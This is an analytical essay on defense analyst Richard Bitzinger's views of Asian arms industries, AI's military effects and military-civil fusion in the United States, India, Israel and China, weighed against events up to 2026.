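# Richard A. Bitzinger on military AI and defense innovation in the Asia-Pacific

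## Who is Richard Bitzinger, and what did he conclude about Asia's arms industries?

Richard A. Bitzinger is a defense analyst who has written since the 1990s about which countries can build their own weapons, why they try, and what they get for the money. Most of that work concerns Asia, and his later writing on artificial intelligence in war grew out of it.

Bitzinger worked for the US Central Intelligence Agency and for RAND, a research corporation closely tied to the Pentagon. According to an early biography from FPRI, a Philadelphia think tank, after RAND he worked at the Defense Budget Project, a Washington nonprofit that studied military spending. He also worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington and, according to ORF's biography, was an associate professor at the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute in Honolulu.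 In 2006 he moved to the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. According to ORCA's biography, *Richard Bitzinger*, he was a senior fellow there until 2021 and ran its Military Transformations Program from 2012 to 2018. His last recorded post is adjunct senior fellow in the same program. The ORCA biography is undated, but it lists a 2021 article, so it dates from that year or later.

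In Bitzinger's writing, a revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a disruptive change in how armed forces fight, which happens when new technology is combined with new doctrine and organization. The fourth industrial revolution (4IR) is his umbrella term for AI, autonomous systems, big data, quantum computing and connected devices. Military-civil fusion (MCF) means that armed forces and civilian firms work together on advanced technology from the earliest stage of research; it is also the name of a Chinese national policy. Spin-on is the adaptation of civilian technology to military use, the reverse of spin-off. Technonationalism, the central idea in his work on Asia, is the belief that a state's security and standing depend on mastering key technologies at home, including arms production.

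### Why smaller powers build weapons

*Towards a Brave New Arms Industry?*, a short book Bitzinger published in 2003 (ebook 2014), gives his general account of "second-tier" arms producers, countries such as Sweden, Israel, South Africa, Brazil, Taiwan, South Korea and, at that time, China. They could make a good range of modern weapons but had far smaller research budgets than the United States and the few other first-tier states.

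Bitzinger's first explanation for why states build their own weapons is fear of losing a supplier, and in most of his cases a supplier had refused to sell. France stopped arms sales to Israel in 1967 and Britain did the same in 1969. By the late 1980s Israel was building fighters, tanks and cruise missiles. The United States refused to sell Taiwan the F-20 fighter, so Taiwan began work on its own. When the United States also withheld an advanced air-to-air missile and the Harpoon anti-ship missile, Taiwan began developing substitutes for both. China lost Soviet military aid in the early 1960s and Western arms after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Depending on foreign weapons also gives the seller influence over a state's policy, on human rights for instance, and Bitzinger counts freedom from that pressure as a separate motive.

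Governments also hoped that arms plants would help the rest of the economy grow, since warships need shipyards and armored vehicles need steel mills. Brazil's aircraft maker Embraer, for example, began as part of a military-led program and later sold regional jets. The arms industry employed over a fifth of Israel's industrial workforce in the 1980s, and in China it employed more than three million people in over 1,000 enterprises. These jobs partly explain why governments kept the plants open even where the weapons were poor value.

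Prestige was another motive. Indonesia set up an aviation industry partly to show that it was a modern industrial nation and a major power in Southeast Asia. South Korea wanted arms to repel an attack from the North, but it also wanted to be taken seriously in the region and was thinking ahead to the period after reunification.

States that decide to make arms tend to climb what the literature calls the ladder of production. They first assemble weapons from imported kits, then build foreign designs under license, and then take over more and more of the development until, in theory, they depend very little on anyone else. Bitzinger notes that scholars disagree about the number of rungs but broadly accept that the climb is gradual.

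### The hub and the spokes

After the Cold War the climb became much harder to pay for. Military budgets fell and the arms market shrank, while each generation of weapons cost more to develop than the last. Development is a fixed cost, so a country that buys 60 fighters spreads it over 60 aircraft, while the United States can spread it over many hundreds. Firms sought greater scale abroad through shared production, joint development and foreign investment. *Globalization of Arms Production and Hierarchical Market Economies*, by the political scientists Choi and Park, likewise describes production costs rising far faster than most national economies grew.

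Bitzinger expected the result to be a hub-and-spoke system. A few large first-tier firms at the center would design and develop weapons and handle systems integration, which means making the radar, missile, airframe and software work as one weapon. These firms would outsource production of niche systems or simpler parts to second-tier states. He thought many of these states would gain technology and money from the arrangement, but they would have to give up self-sufficiency, their original reason for building arms industries.

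Bitzinger judged that the second tier was unlikely to expand much in quantity or quality over the following ten to fifteen years. He also argued that if production was going to spread across borders anyway, Western governments should apply stricter export controls to fewer technologies.

### *Arming Asia*

In *Arming Asia*, Bitzinger (2017) asked whether self-reliance in arms is a viable strategy, using China, India, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia as cases. The journal article *Defense Industries in Asia and the Technonationalist Impulse* (2016) presented the argument in brief.

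Bitzinger's argument starts from the motives in the 2003 book but weighs them differently. He names three aims for South Korea: independence from foreign suppliers, economic development, and a higher military and political standing in Asia. He suggests the third may be the most important. If so, a program can survive a long run of bad results because it exists for status, and its cost per tank would not settle whether to continue it.

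A country can learn license production by doing it, but original design takes experienced engineers and a large, steady research budget. Bitzinger found that most Asian arms industries had neither. He called India, Japan and South Korea "late innovators" at best, despite decades of effort. China's research spending was also modest by his estimate. He assumed it was 5 to 7.5 percent of a 2010 military budget of about $78 billion, which works out to roughly $4 billion to $6 billion.

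A modern weapon's value comes increasingly from its sensors, software and data links, and less from the hull or airframe that carries them. In a commentary for RSIS, Bitzinger (2010) wrote that Asian firms would have to leave behind "metal-bashing industrial-age weapons production", spend far more on research, and build stronger links to civilian industry. He also doubted that self-sufficiency was still the best model, and thought Asian states should consider developing new weapons with Western firms, even in a "decidedly subordinate role".

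Bitzinger concluded that home-built weapons give most militaries in the region only part of the capability they need, and that these militaries must import the most advanced equipment. A country can therefore produce many weapons and still depend on foreign suppliers. His main criticism of self-reliance is that the state pays a premium to make its own arms and must also buy from abroad.

His verdicts vary considerably by country. He rated China highest, as the possible exception to the rule about imports. He credited it with significant progress since the mid-1990s, though he thought it faced the same trouble as its neighbors once it had to innovate and not just catch up. By 2020 he was more impressed. *Strategic Contours of China's Arms Transfers* (Raska and Bitzinger, 2020), written with his RSIS colleague Michael Raska, describes China's shift from major importer to "increasingly competitive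 exporter". India also has a large and broad industry, but he rated its success as modest. His evidence included many press reports on the long-delayed Arjun tank and the state research agency behind it.

The 2003 book is the better guide to Taiwan. Taiwan built weapons that others refused to sell it, which was a kind of success, but it also meant that Washington's refusals strongly influenced what the island's engineers worked on. Bitzinger grouped Taiwan with South Korea, Singapore and Indonesia as newly industrialized producers with modest but growing arms industries.

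Bitzinger was bluntest about Southeast Asia. In a 2013 article, he called most of the region's efforts "decidedly disappointing" and found few firms that could sustain themselves economically or technologically. Thailand, for example, had assembled German-designed trainer jets from kits in the 1980s and more recently completed a patrol vessel to a British design. That puts it near the bottom of the ladder after thirty years. He did see renewed interest, with new initiatives in Indonesia and Malaysia.

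### South Korea, worked through

South Korea shows best how the argument runs, and it is also where the argument has had the most trouble.

South Korea began developing its arms industry in earnest in the early 1970s, after the Nixon Doctrine had reduced American defense commitments in Asia and made it easier for allies to obtain American military technology. The government started the Yulgok Project, a program to build a basic capacity for self-defense, and adopted a policy of buying Korean weapons first. According to Bitzinger, by 1995 the country produced nearly 80 percent of its arms domestically, including aircraft and submarines.

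That is an impressive degree of self-reliance, but much of the industry's capacity sat idle. In 1983 the government had given chosen firms exclusive rights to make particular categories of equipment, to protect them from competition. Choi and Park report that at one point in the late 1980s the plants ran at 59.9 percent of capacity, because the Korean military alone could not buy enough to keep them busy. For the turn of the century, Bitzinger put the figure at about 60 percent for the industry as a whole and only 36 percent for ordnance and ammunition. Such idle capacity is a practical drawback of technonationalism, although a government that fears invasion might reasonably consider some of it insurance.

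In 2006 the government of Roh Moo-hyun changed course. It decided to phase out the exclusive rights by 2008, and it set up a single agency for buying weapons and promoting their export. The chaebols, South Korea's big family-owned conglomerates, also reorganized. Starting in 2014, the Hanwha group, whose chairman wanted to build a Korean Lockheed Martin, bought two defense firms from Samsung for about $1.8 billion and another from Doosan for $604 million. These purchases added howitzers, radars and armored vehicles to its ammunition and rockets. Another office, opened in 2018, must process firms' export requests within seven days if they are routine and within thirty if several ministries are involved.

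South Korea's arms sales abroad rose from an estimated $250 million in 2006 to $3.19 billion in 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which measures arms transfers by an index based on production costs, found that Korean exports grew by 210 percent between 2011–15 and 2016–20, the fastest rise among the top twenty exporters. Poland later agreed to buy tanks, howitzers and light fighters worth about $15 billion, and the United Arab Emirates ordered surface-to-air missiles for an estimated $3.5 billion.

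Choi and Park attribute this to the structure of Korea's economy. The owner of a chaebol can commit the whole group to a new market without bargaining with other shareholders or unions, and the state can target its pressure and subsidies fairly precisely at a handful of large firms. This lets Korean firms adapt known products quickly. Hanwha sold Finland used howitzers with upgrades because Finland had a tight budget. It sold India a version modified for desert heat, with half the parts made in India because the country wanted local jobs.

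### What the exports do to his argument

Korea's record counts against Bitzinger's 2003 forecast. The forecast ran to somewhere between 2013 and 2018, and in those years Korea, a second-tier producer, expanded very fast in both quantity and sophistication without becoming a spoke in another producer's hub-and-spoke system. It also kept its high level of domestic production.

Korea is unusual, though. In the SIPRI figures that Choi and Park reprint, the combined exports of Israel, Sweden and South Africa rose about 7 percent, from 5,167 index points in 2011–15 to 5,505 in 2016–20, while Swedish exports fell by more than half. The 2003 book also treated China as second-tier, and including it turns the rise into a 2 percent fall. These figures measure exports rather than production and cover only four countries in the tier, but "unlikely to expand much" describes the group without Korea rather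 well.

Park and Thakkar (2024), in *Filling the weapons procurement gap in the Indo-Pacific*, think that accounts such as Bitzinger's *Arming Asia* look too much at the seller. They list the book among the works that left second-tier producers two options, to move toward a liberal market or to stay technonationalist and bear the cost. The leading producers design for their own armed forces, which want to project power across oceans, so they either build weapons far beyond what a regional power needs or neglect whole categories. The United States has not built diesel-electric submarines since the 1950s, and NATO armies neglected their artillery during two decades of counterinsurgency. Indonesia wanted diesel-electric submarines and India wanted howitzers, and both bought from South Korea, which by 2023 held about two-thirds of the world howitzer market. Bitzinger had compared second-tier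 industries with the technological frontier, but many buyers compare them with their own requirements, which a producer some way behind the frontier may meet exactly.

Bitzinger could reply that he doubted Korea's ability to innovate at the frontier, not its ability to manufacture. He called the country an excellent example of how far a mid-level producer can get. Choi and Park themselves find that the growth came mostly from artillery, aircraft and ships, which improve by small steps. Park and Thakkar, citing Bitzinger, observe that second-tier suppliers often start from foreign designs under license. He could also add that Korea prospered only after it stopped relying on its own army as a customer. Choi and Park agree with him on this point, calling technonationalism in an age of globalization costly and, in the long run, unsustainable.

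Korea's missiles are harder for Bitzinger to explain away. An air-defense interceptor needs radar, guidance and a command network, all areas where he thought Asian industries were weak. In a June survey of the region's arms makers, Fortune (2026) highlighted the Korean firm LIG Defense & Aerospace as a supplier of interceptors, alongside Hanwha and its land systems in Europe. Asian defense spending also rose 6 percent in 2025, to about $573 billion out of some $2.6 trillion worldwide. Those totals don't directly measure Korea's share, and part of the demand may be temporary. The magazine points to fighting in the Middle East that has strained American stocks, and to Western factories that lack the scale and skilled labor to refill them quickly. Bitzinger could fairly ask what happens to Korean orders when those factories catch up. But the shortage has already lasted long enough for Korean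 firms to build a customer base, which is much of what he thought second-tier states could not do for themselves.

### Was it an arms race?

Around 2010, Bitzinger wrote several times about whether all this building and buying meant that Asian countries were arming against one another. In *Military Modernization in the Asia-Pacific*, Bitzinger (2009) argued that since the mid-1990s many countries had gone well beyond replacing old equipment with newer versions. They had acquired new abilities, such as stealth, strikes from a distance and much better command and control. His article on navies, *A new arms race?* (2009), found the same pattern at sea from Japan to India.

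In *A new arms race?*, a separate article on Southeast Asia's arms purchases, Bitzinger (2010) concluded that the region was not in an arms race. He used a test from existing theory, which requires states that regard each other as adversaries, purchases made explicitly in response to a rival's, and an intention to dominate the rival through arming and intimidation. He acknowledged that Southeast Asian governments were on a "shopping spree" funded by rising budgets, but concluded that their behavior did not fit that pattern. They also mostly bought weapons in small numbers.

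Bitzinger's "no" rests on a demanding definition. It depends on buyers' intentions, which are hard to observe, and a government that buys submarines because its neighbor has some will seldom say so. A looser test, based only on whether neighbors' purchases tend to rise together, would include more cases, but it would also include countries that had simply grown richer at the same time. Bitzinger still thought the rearmament was significant because of the types of weapons involved, since a small number of submarines or long-range missiles can give a navy new options, whatever the buyer intended.

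## Does Bitzinger expect AI to revolutionize warfare?

Bitzinger expects AI to change warfare fundamentally, but over decades, and mainly for a few large, technologically advanced countries. He is cautious because of the previous revolution in military affairs, which its advocates expected information technology to bring about in the 1990s and 2000s. He wrote about that revolution for some fifteen years and ended up disappointed.

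### Modernization without transformation

In *Come the Revolution*, Bitzinger (2005) credited Asia-Pacific militaries with impressive progress in modernization but denied that this amounted to transformation. A navy modernizes when it replaces an old frigate with a better one, but to transform, it must also change its doctrine and organization so that the new equipment lets it fight differently. Leong (2006), in *Implications of Those Transformations for Southeast Asia*, quotes the article's definition of transformation as the promise of "a paradigm shift in the character and conduct of warfare". Bitzinger used almost the same words about AI seventeen years later.

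By 2009 Bitzinger thought that equipment purchases had given China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore in particular the "kernel" of a transformed military. The main obstacles were the other requirements, which are harder to buy. *The Defence Industry in the Post-Transformational World* (Bitzinger 2008), a paper on the United States, lists them as new doctrine and organization, engineers who can combine separate systems into one network, a reformed procurement system, and leaders who will fund the changes and push them through.

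Leong, then at a Malaysian research institute, explained why most of Southeast Asia held back from an American-style military transformation. The cost was prohibitive, and every country except Singapore lacked the trained people and the technology. He also doubted that the region needed one. Its governments put economic development first and did not see one another as threats, and Malaysia had beaten a communist insurgency without exotic technology. For such a country, gradual modernization was a sensible choice.

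### The revolution that overpromised

Bitzinger found that the American military did not transform either, although it had the money and the technology. Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary from 2001 to 2006, made transformation the Pentagon's guiding principle. The central idea was network-centric warfare, in which sensors, commanders and weapons share one picture of the battlefield, so that a force can react faster and needs less armor. The army's version was the Future Combat System, a $160 billion program for eighteen variants of a light vehicle, all linked by real-time communications.

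Bitzinger reported that by 2008 the program's price had more than doubled and the army had dropped some planned capabilities. The navy had cancelled three of its first six Littoral Combat Ships, another showpiece. In Iraq, small and lightly armored units were learning that information about insurgents was often incomplete or out of date, and that a little extra protection saved lives. Bitzinger concluded that the United States was engaged in "modernization-plus", a phrase he took from the scholars Peter Dombrowski and Andrew Ross. It was buying improved, better-connected versions of familiar weapons, mostly from the same large contractors.

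*Can the Defence Industry Still Innovate?* (RSIS, 2012) extended his criticism to the whole arms industry. It distinguishes sustaining innovation, which improves existing technology step by step, from disruptive innovation, which changes warfare quickly and radically. The revolution was supposed to be disruptive, but Bitzinger called the results disappointing. He saw some benefit in this, since upgrades to existing weapons can be nearly as effective as new technology and are easier to absorb. But slower progress in the most advanced technology would also give China time to catch up. His list of failed projects included unmanned combat aircraft. Ten years later he cited Ukraine's success against Russian tanks with simpler armed drones, so the failure of those early programs was a poor guide to what drones would do.

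In RSIS's *4IR* (2021), Bitzinger's final verdict was that information technology had overpromised and underdelivered, because armed forces had changed cautiously and by degrees. Advocates had expected it to bring military superiority through information dominance, networked forces and long-range precision strike. All three advantages had arrived to some extent, but without disrupting warfare. In 2022 he still credited better sensors, networks and guided weapons with making war faster, more precise and more lethal.

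### Why AI might be different

Bitzinger (2022), in *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA*, takes his account of the history from his colleague Michael Raska, who divides it into six waves:

1. In the 1980s, Soviet theorists described a military-technical revolution based on "reconnaissance-strike complexes", which join sensors to long-range weapons.
2. In the early 1990s, the US military studied and refined the Soviet idea.
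3. In the mid-to-late 1990s, it developed a version based on information technology.
4. In the early 2000s, Rumsfeld put part of that version into practice.
5. From the mid-2000s, analysts increasingly questioned the whole concept.
6. AI is now starting a new wave, which Raska considers a real disruption because weapons, doctrine and organization will all change.

The first five waves are stages in the history of one idea, which began in Soviet theory and ended in American disillusion. They give no reason to expect the next wave to succeed, so the case for AI has to rest on what AI can do.

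The networks of the 1990s carried data to people, who still had to interpret it. Bitzinger argues that AI could interpret data from many sensors itself, quickly enough for a commander to act on the result, and could also control weapons. He describes armed robots in the air, at sea and on land that might need a person only to approve lethal force, and swarms of drones controlled by a single soldier. Machines that did both jobs would take over much of the work that armed forces now organize their staffs and units around, which would be a larger change than giving the same staffs better displays.

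Bitzinger links military technology to geopolitical power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 article for a defense technology summit in Singapore, Raska and Bitzinger wrote that "in theory" possession of AI means more effective weapons, which bring greater military power and therefore greater geopolitical power. They added that success would depend less on the technology itself than on steady funding, organizational expertise and institutions agile enough to put new ideas into practice. In 2022, Bitzinger made the same argument about advanced military technology in general, but he dropped "in theory" and called technology perhaps the most crucial factor in military advantage. He had just quoted three scholars who consider doctrine and organization no less important.

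Bitzinger's more cautious 2019 version of the argument is the better one, because each step from new technology to military power to leverage over other countries can fail. Software that recognizes objects in photographs can be used in a weapon only after engineers have made it work despite smoke, camouflage and jamming. The weapon adds to a country's power only if its troops learn to fight with it, and that power gives the country leverage only until its rivals catch up. Bitzinger describes the second step failing in the Rumsfeld years, when the United States acquired much of the technology but kept fighting in much the same way.

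### Decades, and a "big boys' club"

Both the 2021 commentary and the 2022 article end with what Bitzinger calls the futurist's caveats. He expects breakthroughs in AI to take decades to have an effect, and he warns against expecting "game-changing" weapons that quickly alter military balances. Spin-on, the military use of commercial technology, is still difficult, especially for countries with weak military research. An army without digital radios and data links also has little data for an AI system to use, and in 2021 RSIS published Bitzinger's estimate that most of the world's militaries were still in the second industrial revolution, the age of steel, oil and the internal combustion engine, and had missed even the digital one.

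In 2022 Bitzinger added that AI could easily become a "big boys' club" limited to a few countries with enough money and technology, as he thought the information-technology revolution had been. He also predicted that highly autonomous armed drones would be too complex to spread widely in the foreseeable future.

A page later he concludes that AI "promises to be a real paradigm shift". Whether that is consistent with his caveats depends on what counts as a revolution. In 2012 he defined disruptive innovation as change that is both radical and very rapid, which excludes a change that takes decades and reaches only a few countries. But in 2008 and again in 2022 he also used the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich's definition, which requires a fundamental change in the character of conflict but sets no time limit. If Bitzinger has this definition in mind, his 2022 position is consistent, because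 a revolution can then be slow and only a few armed forces need to complete it.

Bitzinger's forecast is consistent but very hard to prove wrong, because he predicts a paradigm shift and allows decades for it. Either little change or a great deal of change by 2035 would fit. In 2008 he criticized the enthusiasts of the day for the same problem, since they could not say how anyone would know that a paradigm shift had arrived. His narrower predictions are more useful because events can contradict them. He expects that AI will not quickly upset military balances, that only a few countries will be able to exploit it fully, and that highly autonomous armed drones will remain rare.

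### The exception for small states

Bitzinger thinks smaller countries can still get some benefit from AI. They can "cherry-pick" particular AI systems and add them to their existing forces without rebuilding those forces around AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bitzinger 2020), a commentary on small navies, explains this in the most detail.

Over the previous twenty years, many Southeast Asian navies had bought modern frigates, corvettes and submarines with good sensors and communications. These ships already served as forward observation posts for their countries. Bitzinger suggested turning a ship such as a frigate into a "mothership", which would operate several kinds of drone and combine what they detect with other intelligence. AI would contribute something different to each kind:

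- **Aerial drones** were already in service with many small navies. AI would process their data faster, so that a navy could watch crowded coastal waters in real time.
- **Underwater drones** were mostly tied to a surface vessel by a control cable, which kept their range short. With AI they could operate alone for long periods, to gather intelligence or to attack.
- **Surface drones** could patrol around the ship with a gun or rockets, hunt for mines, act as decoys, or jam and deceive enemy sensors.

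AI would also let the sea drones work in swarms. Bitzinger cites a 2019 report by RAND, his former employer, on the advantages of a team of cooperating vehicles over a single more sophisticated one. A team covers a larger area and can keep working after losing a vehicle. This suits a small navy, which can afford many simple craft more easily than another frigate and its crew. In contested waters such as the South China Sea, the main benefit would be earlier warning of intruders.

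Bitzinger acknowledges that navigation, sensors, and command and control are all difficult for AI, especially under water, where satellite positioning does not work and radio signals barely travel. Navies must also decide how much autonomy to allow an armed drone, which is both an ethical and a technical question. He therefore expects small militaries to adopt AI slowly and for narrow purposes, at least at first.

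The mothership also seems a demanding form of cherry-picking, because drones in the air, on the surface and under water must work with a frigate as a single system. Buying one surveillance drone is easy, but this takes integration skills that Bitzinger considered scarce in Asia. Singapore's navy is the only one he names as pursuing the idea, for its planned Multi-Role Combat Vessel. In 2019, he and Raska had named Singapore as a country that may have the resources to acquire advanced military technology.

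His academic work concentrates on similarly capable countries. According to ORCA, he published *Military-Technological Innovation in Small States* in the Journal of Strategic Studies in 2021, with Israel and Singapore as its cases. Both have small populations but are rich, and in his 2022 article Bitzinger classes them as countries that see technology as a critical way to multiply their military strength. Their experience is a poor guide to Thailand or the Philippines. In the same article, he suggests that poorer countries can add simple robots, some AI and offensive cyber tools to their existing forces at fairly low cost, which is more modest and probably more realistic.

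### The forecasts in 2026

AI has advanced much faster than a forecast in decades would suggest. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. The pace has since increased.

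However, Bitzinger's "decades" referred to military effects, and METR's tasks are largely software work. They don't involve an enemy who jams the signal, or a navy that has to rewrite its doctrine and retrain its crews. The results do weaken one possible reason for expecting a long wait, that the technology would take decades to mature. The remaining reasons concern the armed forces' procurement, training, organization and trust in the machines.

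Singapore's mothership shows how slow procurement can be. Bitzinger wrote in 2020 that the navy was exploring the concept and would deploy the ship in the next decade. The shipbuilder launched the first of six vessels in October 2025, and the navy expects deliveries to begin in 2028. Even in a rich country with a capable defense industry, the first delivery would come eight years after his commentary, and the crews will then need time to learn what the ship and its drones can do together. Simpler systems arrive sooner. Singapore's navy began operational patrols with uncrewed surface vessels in early 2025, much as Bitzinger had suggested.

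The war in Ukraine fits his forecasts less well. Both sides now use attack drones with onboard software that can stay locked on a target through the last part of the flight, after jamming has cut the operator's signal. A person normally still chooses the target, so these are not the highly autonomous weapons that Bitzinger expected to remain rare. That prediction has held up so far. But limited autonomy has spread within a few years because it is simple. It runs on cheap hardware and solves one pressing problem. Ukraine is also not one of the "big boys", although it is fighting for survival and has had a great deal of foreign help.

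Drones have also changed the fighting there quickly, mostly through large numbers of cheap drones with human pilots. The change shows that armed forces can adapt in a few years when they are desperate. It is weaker evidence about AI, though it appears to directly contradict his warning about game-changing weapons.

Bitzinger expected the benefits of AI to stay with a "big boys' club" of a few large countries. That expectation looks weakest for cyber operations, because states can develop cyber tools without industrial facilities such as shipyards, and AI models can now do much of the work of a skilled attacker. This is consistent with Bitzinger's own remark that small states could add offensive cyber systems cheaply.

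Breaking into a network is only part of a military operation, though. A cyber unit also has to find out which systems matter to the enemy and stay inside them undetected, possibly for months. A small state that uses an American company's model also depends on that company and on Washington for continued access. Israel and Taiwan were in much the same position with aircraft and missiles when they decided to build their own.

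## How does commercial AI reach armed forces, and how well does China manage it?

Commercial AI reaches armed forces either as finished products adapted for military use or through military-civil fusion. Bitzinger and Yoram Evron, a political scientist at the University of Haifa who specializes in China, expect fusion to matter more and more in competition between states. China has pursued fusion with unusual ambition, but they judge the results mixed so far.

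In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), Evron and Bitzinger argue that commercial firms now lead in computing, communications and AI. During the Cold War, defense laboratories and arms firms led in many fields, and civilian industry adopted what they developed. In his 2022 article, Bitzinger put commercial research spending worldwide at about ten times military research spending, though his source dates from 2006. An armed force that deals only with its traditional suppliers therefore misses most of the relevant research. The argument applies best to software and electronics. Submarines and ballistic missiles have no civilian market, so their makers have less to learn from commercial firms.

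### From the laboratory to the unit

Fusion starts with officials finding out which companies and universities are working on something useful, and with those organizations finding out what the military wants. China's armed forces opened a website for this in 2015, where they post requests and civilian organizations send in proposals.

The next step is joint research. Engineers then adapt the result to military conditions, for example by protecting it against hacking and connecting it to existing weapons and radios. After that, the military has to buy it, which requires budget funding and a production contract. Finally, units have to train with the new system and change how they fight. Evron described the process through the adaptation step in an interview with Kuo (2023), in *Military-Civil Fusion*.

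Civil-military integration (CMI) begins later in a technology's life than military-civil fusion does. Bitzinger's example is the microelectronics industry of the 1960s, whose civilian firms developed integrated circuits that arms makers then built into weapons. In fusion, he writes, the civilian and military sectors both add to and draw from a common "technology well". Integration mainly promised cheaper weapons and faster production, while *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Military-Civil Fusion* presents fusion as "a competitive strategy", a way to get ahead of rivals.

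The distinction is less clear in practice. In the book's fourth chapter, *MCF in China*, Evron and Bitzinger (2023) call Chinese fusion "basically a new phase" of the older strategy. Large language models also followed the older pattern. Companies developed them for civilian customers, largely without a military partner, and armed forces mostly sought them after they had become famous. If the most powerful commercial AI continues to be developed this way, skill in buying and adapting it may matter more than joint research at the start.

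Companies have good reasons to avoid military work at any stage. Security rules limit whom they can hire and where else they can sell. They worry about losing control of their intellectual property, which may be a young firm's only asset. Procurement is so slow that a start-up can run out of money while a ministry decides, and the orders are often small. Established arms firms know the rules and would rather not have new competitors. In democracies, employees may also refuse to do military work on ethical grounds. Where the state owns the arms industry, Evron and Bitzinger see the established firms' political influence as the biggest obstacle.

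### The United States, India and Israel

The book compares the United States, China, India and Israel. Evron told Kuo that all four have a large arms industry, a lively civilian technology sector, strong strategic reasons to modernize and an active policy of fusion. Because all four countries meet these conditions, the comparison can help explain why some well-placed countries do better than others, but not how much each condition matters.

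In the 1990s the Pentagon funded several programs for technology with both civilian and military uses, but most disappointed. Its main new channel is the Defense Innovation Unit, which aims to bring commercial technology into service early. The best-known early AI effort, Project Maven, used AI to analyze drone video. Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 after employees protested, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

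Relations with the AI companies then became much closer. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop national-security uses of their most advanced models. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed the companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic went to court in March.

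This dispute fits the book's account less easily than Maven does. Google left Maven in 2018 after its employees objected. In 2026 a company that already supplied the military wanted to continue on its own terms, and the government responded with a penalty that went well beyond ending a contract. Such pressure may make existing suppliers comply, but it may also deter companies that have never worked for the military, which the Defense Innovation Unit was set up to attract. Although a Chinese company seems very unlikely to sue the PLA, the dispute seems to weaken the contrast between an American state that courts companies and a Chinese one that directs them.

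India has a strong software industry and tense borders with Pakistan and China, but its military-civil fusion has stayed small. The main channel, Innovation for Defence Excellence, runs competitions for start-ups, and the drone maker ideaForge is one of the young firms that have won military contracts. Evron and Bitzinger blame the small scale on low research spending, a cautious bureaucracy and the dominance of state-owned arms makers. India's aims also conflict, because the forces want suitable equipment while the government wants Indian industry to make it. Bitzinger made the same complaint about technonationalism in his earlier work.

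Israel has the closest ties between soldiers and engineers. Many founders of its technology companies served in elite technical units of the military, and the state's Meimad program supports small firms whose products have both civilian and military uses. Evron and Bitzinger link the resulting technology to a change in doctrine, from large ground offensives to precise long-range strikes, which the technology made more practical. Their book came out four months before October 2023, when Hamas used cheap drones and bulldozers to get through a heavily automated border fence. Israel's excellent sensors and software did not prevent the surprise attack or the long ground war in Gaza that followed.

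### China's earlier attempts

Bitzinger had followed the links between China's arms makers and its civilian industry since the early 2000s, and for most of that time he was unimpressed by them. He reviews their history in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021), a collection of three essays.

From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, Chinese weapons factories with too little work switched to civilian goods. By the mid-1990s, they made 70 percent of the country's taxis and about 65 percent of its motorcycles. By the end of the decade, civilian goods made up an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the defense industry's output by value. The switch kept factories busy, but many lost money, and almost no civilian technology went into weapons.

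From the mid-1990s to 2017, the Chinese government told arms makers to look for useful technology in the civilian economy. The policy worked best in shipbuilding. Shipyards had bought huge dry docks and computerized cutting tools for commercial orders and had learned from Japanese, South Korean and German partners. They could use both the equipment and the expertise to build warships. Military electronics gained from the growth of commercial telecommunications. Military aviation gained little, because airliners and fighters have little technology in common and separate enterprises built them. Bitzinger cites an estimate by Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of the Chinese arms industry, that fewer than 1 percent of the country's commercial high-tech firms ever did defense work.

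By this logic, AI should be an easier case than aviation, because the same engineers, chips and data centers can serve civilian and military customers, much as one shipyard can build both tankers and destroyers. The rules and interests that keep civilian firms out of defense work could still get in the way.

### Fusion under Xi Jinping

Hu Jintao used the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and his successor, Xi Jinping, made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 Beijing created the powerful Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development to oversee it and issued a special five-year plan that put AI among the priorities. The PLA was then moving from "informationized" warfare, in which computers and networks make existing forces more effective, toward "intelligentized" warfare, which AI would shape. Bitzinger considered the policy far more ambitious than anything the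 United States was attempting. He also wrote that it encouraged companies outside the defense industry to sell directly to the military for the first time. Evron's essay in the same collection casts some doubt on that claim, since China's cabinet had ordered the military to open its purchasing to civilian firms in 2005, mainly for parts.

Local governments also promoted military-civil fusion. By mid-2019 there were 32 "demonstration bases", industrial zones that favored companies doing joint military and civilian work. Sichuan province offered companies with fusion products an amount equal to 2 percent of their research spending, up to 10 million yuan. A company would have to spend 500 million yuan on research to receive the maximum, so the offer was worth little to a small start-up.

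Chinese civilian firms' participation in defense work remained low. Evron reports that around 2,000 of them held licenses to supply the defense system in early 2019. According to official Chinese sources, less than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian firms took part in military development and production in 2016. Evron compares this with the United States, where over 90 percent of military technology supposedly also has civilian uses. The comparison is poor because one figure counts companies and the other counts technologies. Counting companies is also a weak way to measure their importance, since a single large AI developer could matter more to the PLA than hundreds of parts makers.

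A private firm needed a license, which took at least half a year to obtain and probably much longer. Zi Yang, then a doctoral student at RSIS, explains in the third essay that the firm also needed a secrecy certificate, for which it had to reorganize itself and accept government inspections. He found that the system was so strict that it turned away companies that could have contributed.

State control explains much of the policy's reach and many of its limits. The party can declare a priority, create a commission and get provinces to spend money on it within a few years. But the state also owns the large arms groups that dominate the market, and the PLA has little bargaining power over them. In early 2019 the PLA still paid them their costs plus 5 percent, so a company that cut the cost of building a radar from 100 million yuan to 80 million would see its profit fall from 5 million to 4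 million. Civilian competitors could change this, but the arms groups and agencies that benefit from it have influence over the rules. In 2019 a Chinese legal newspaper reported that interested parties had deliberately blocked legislation that fusion required.

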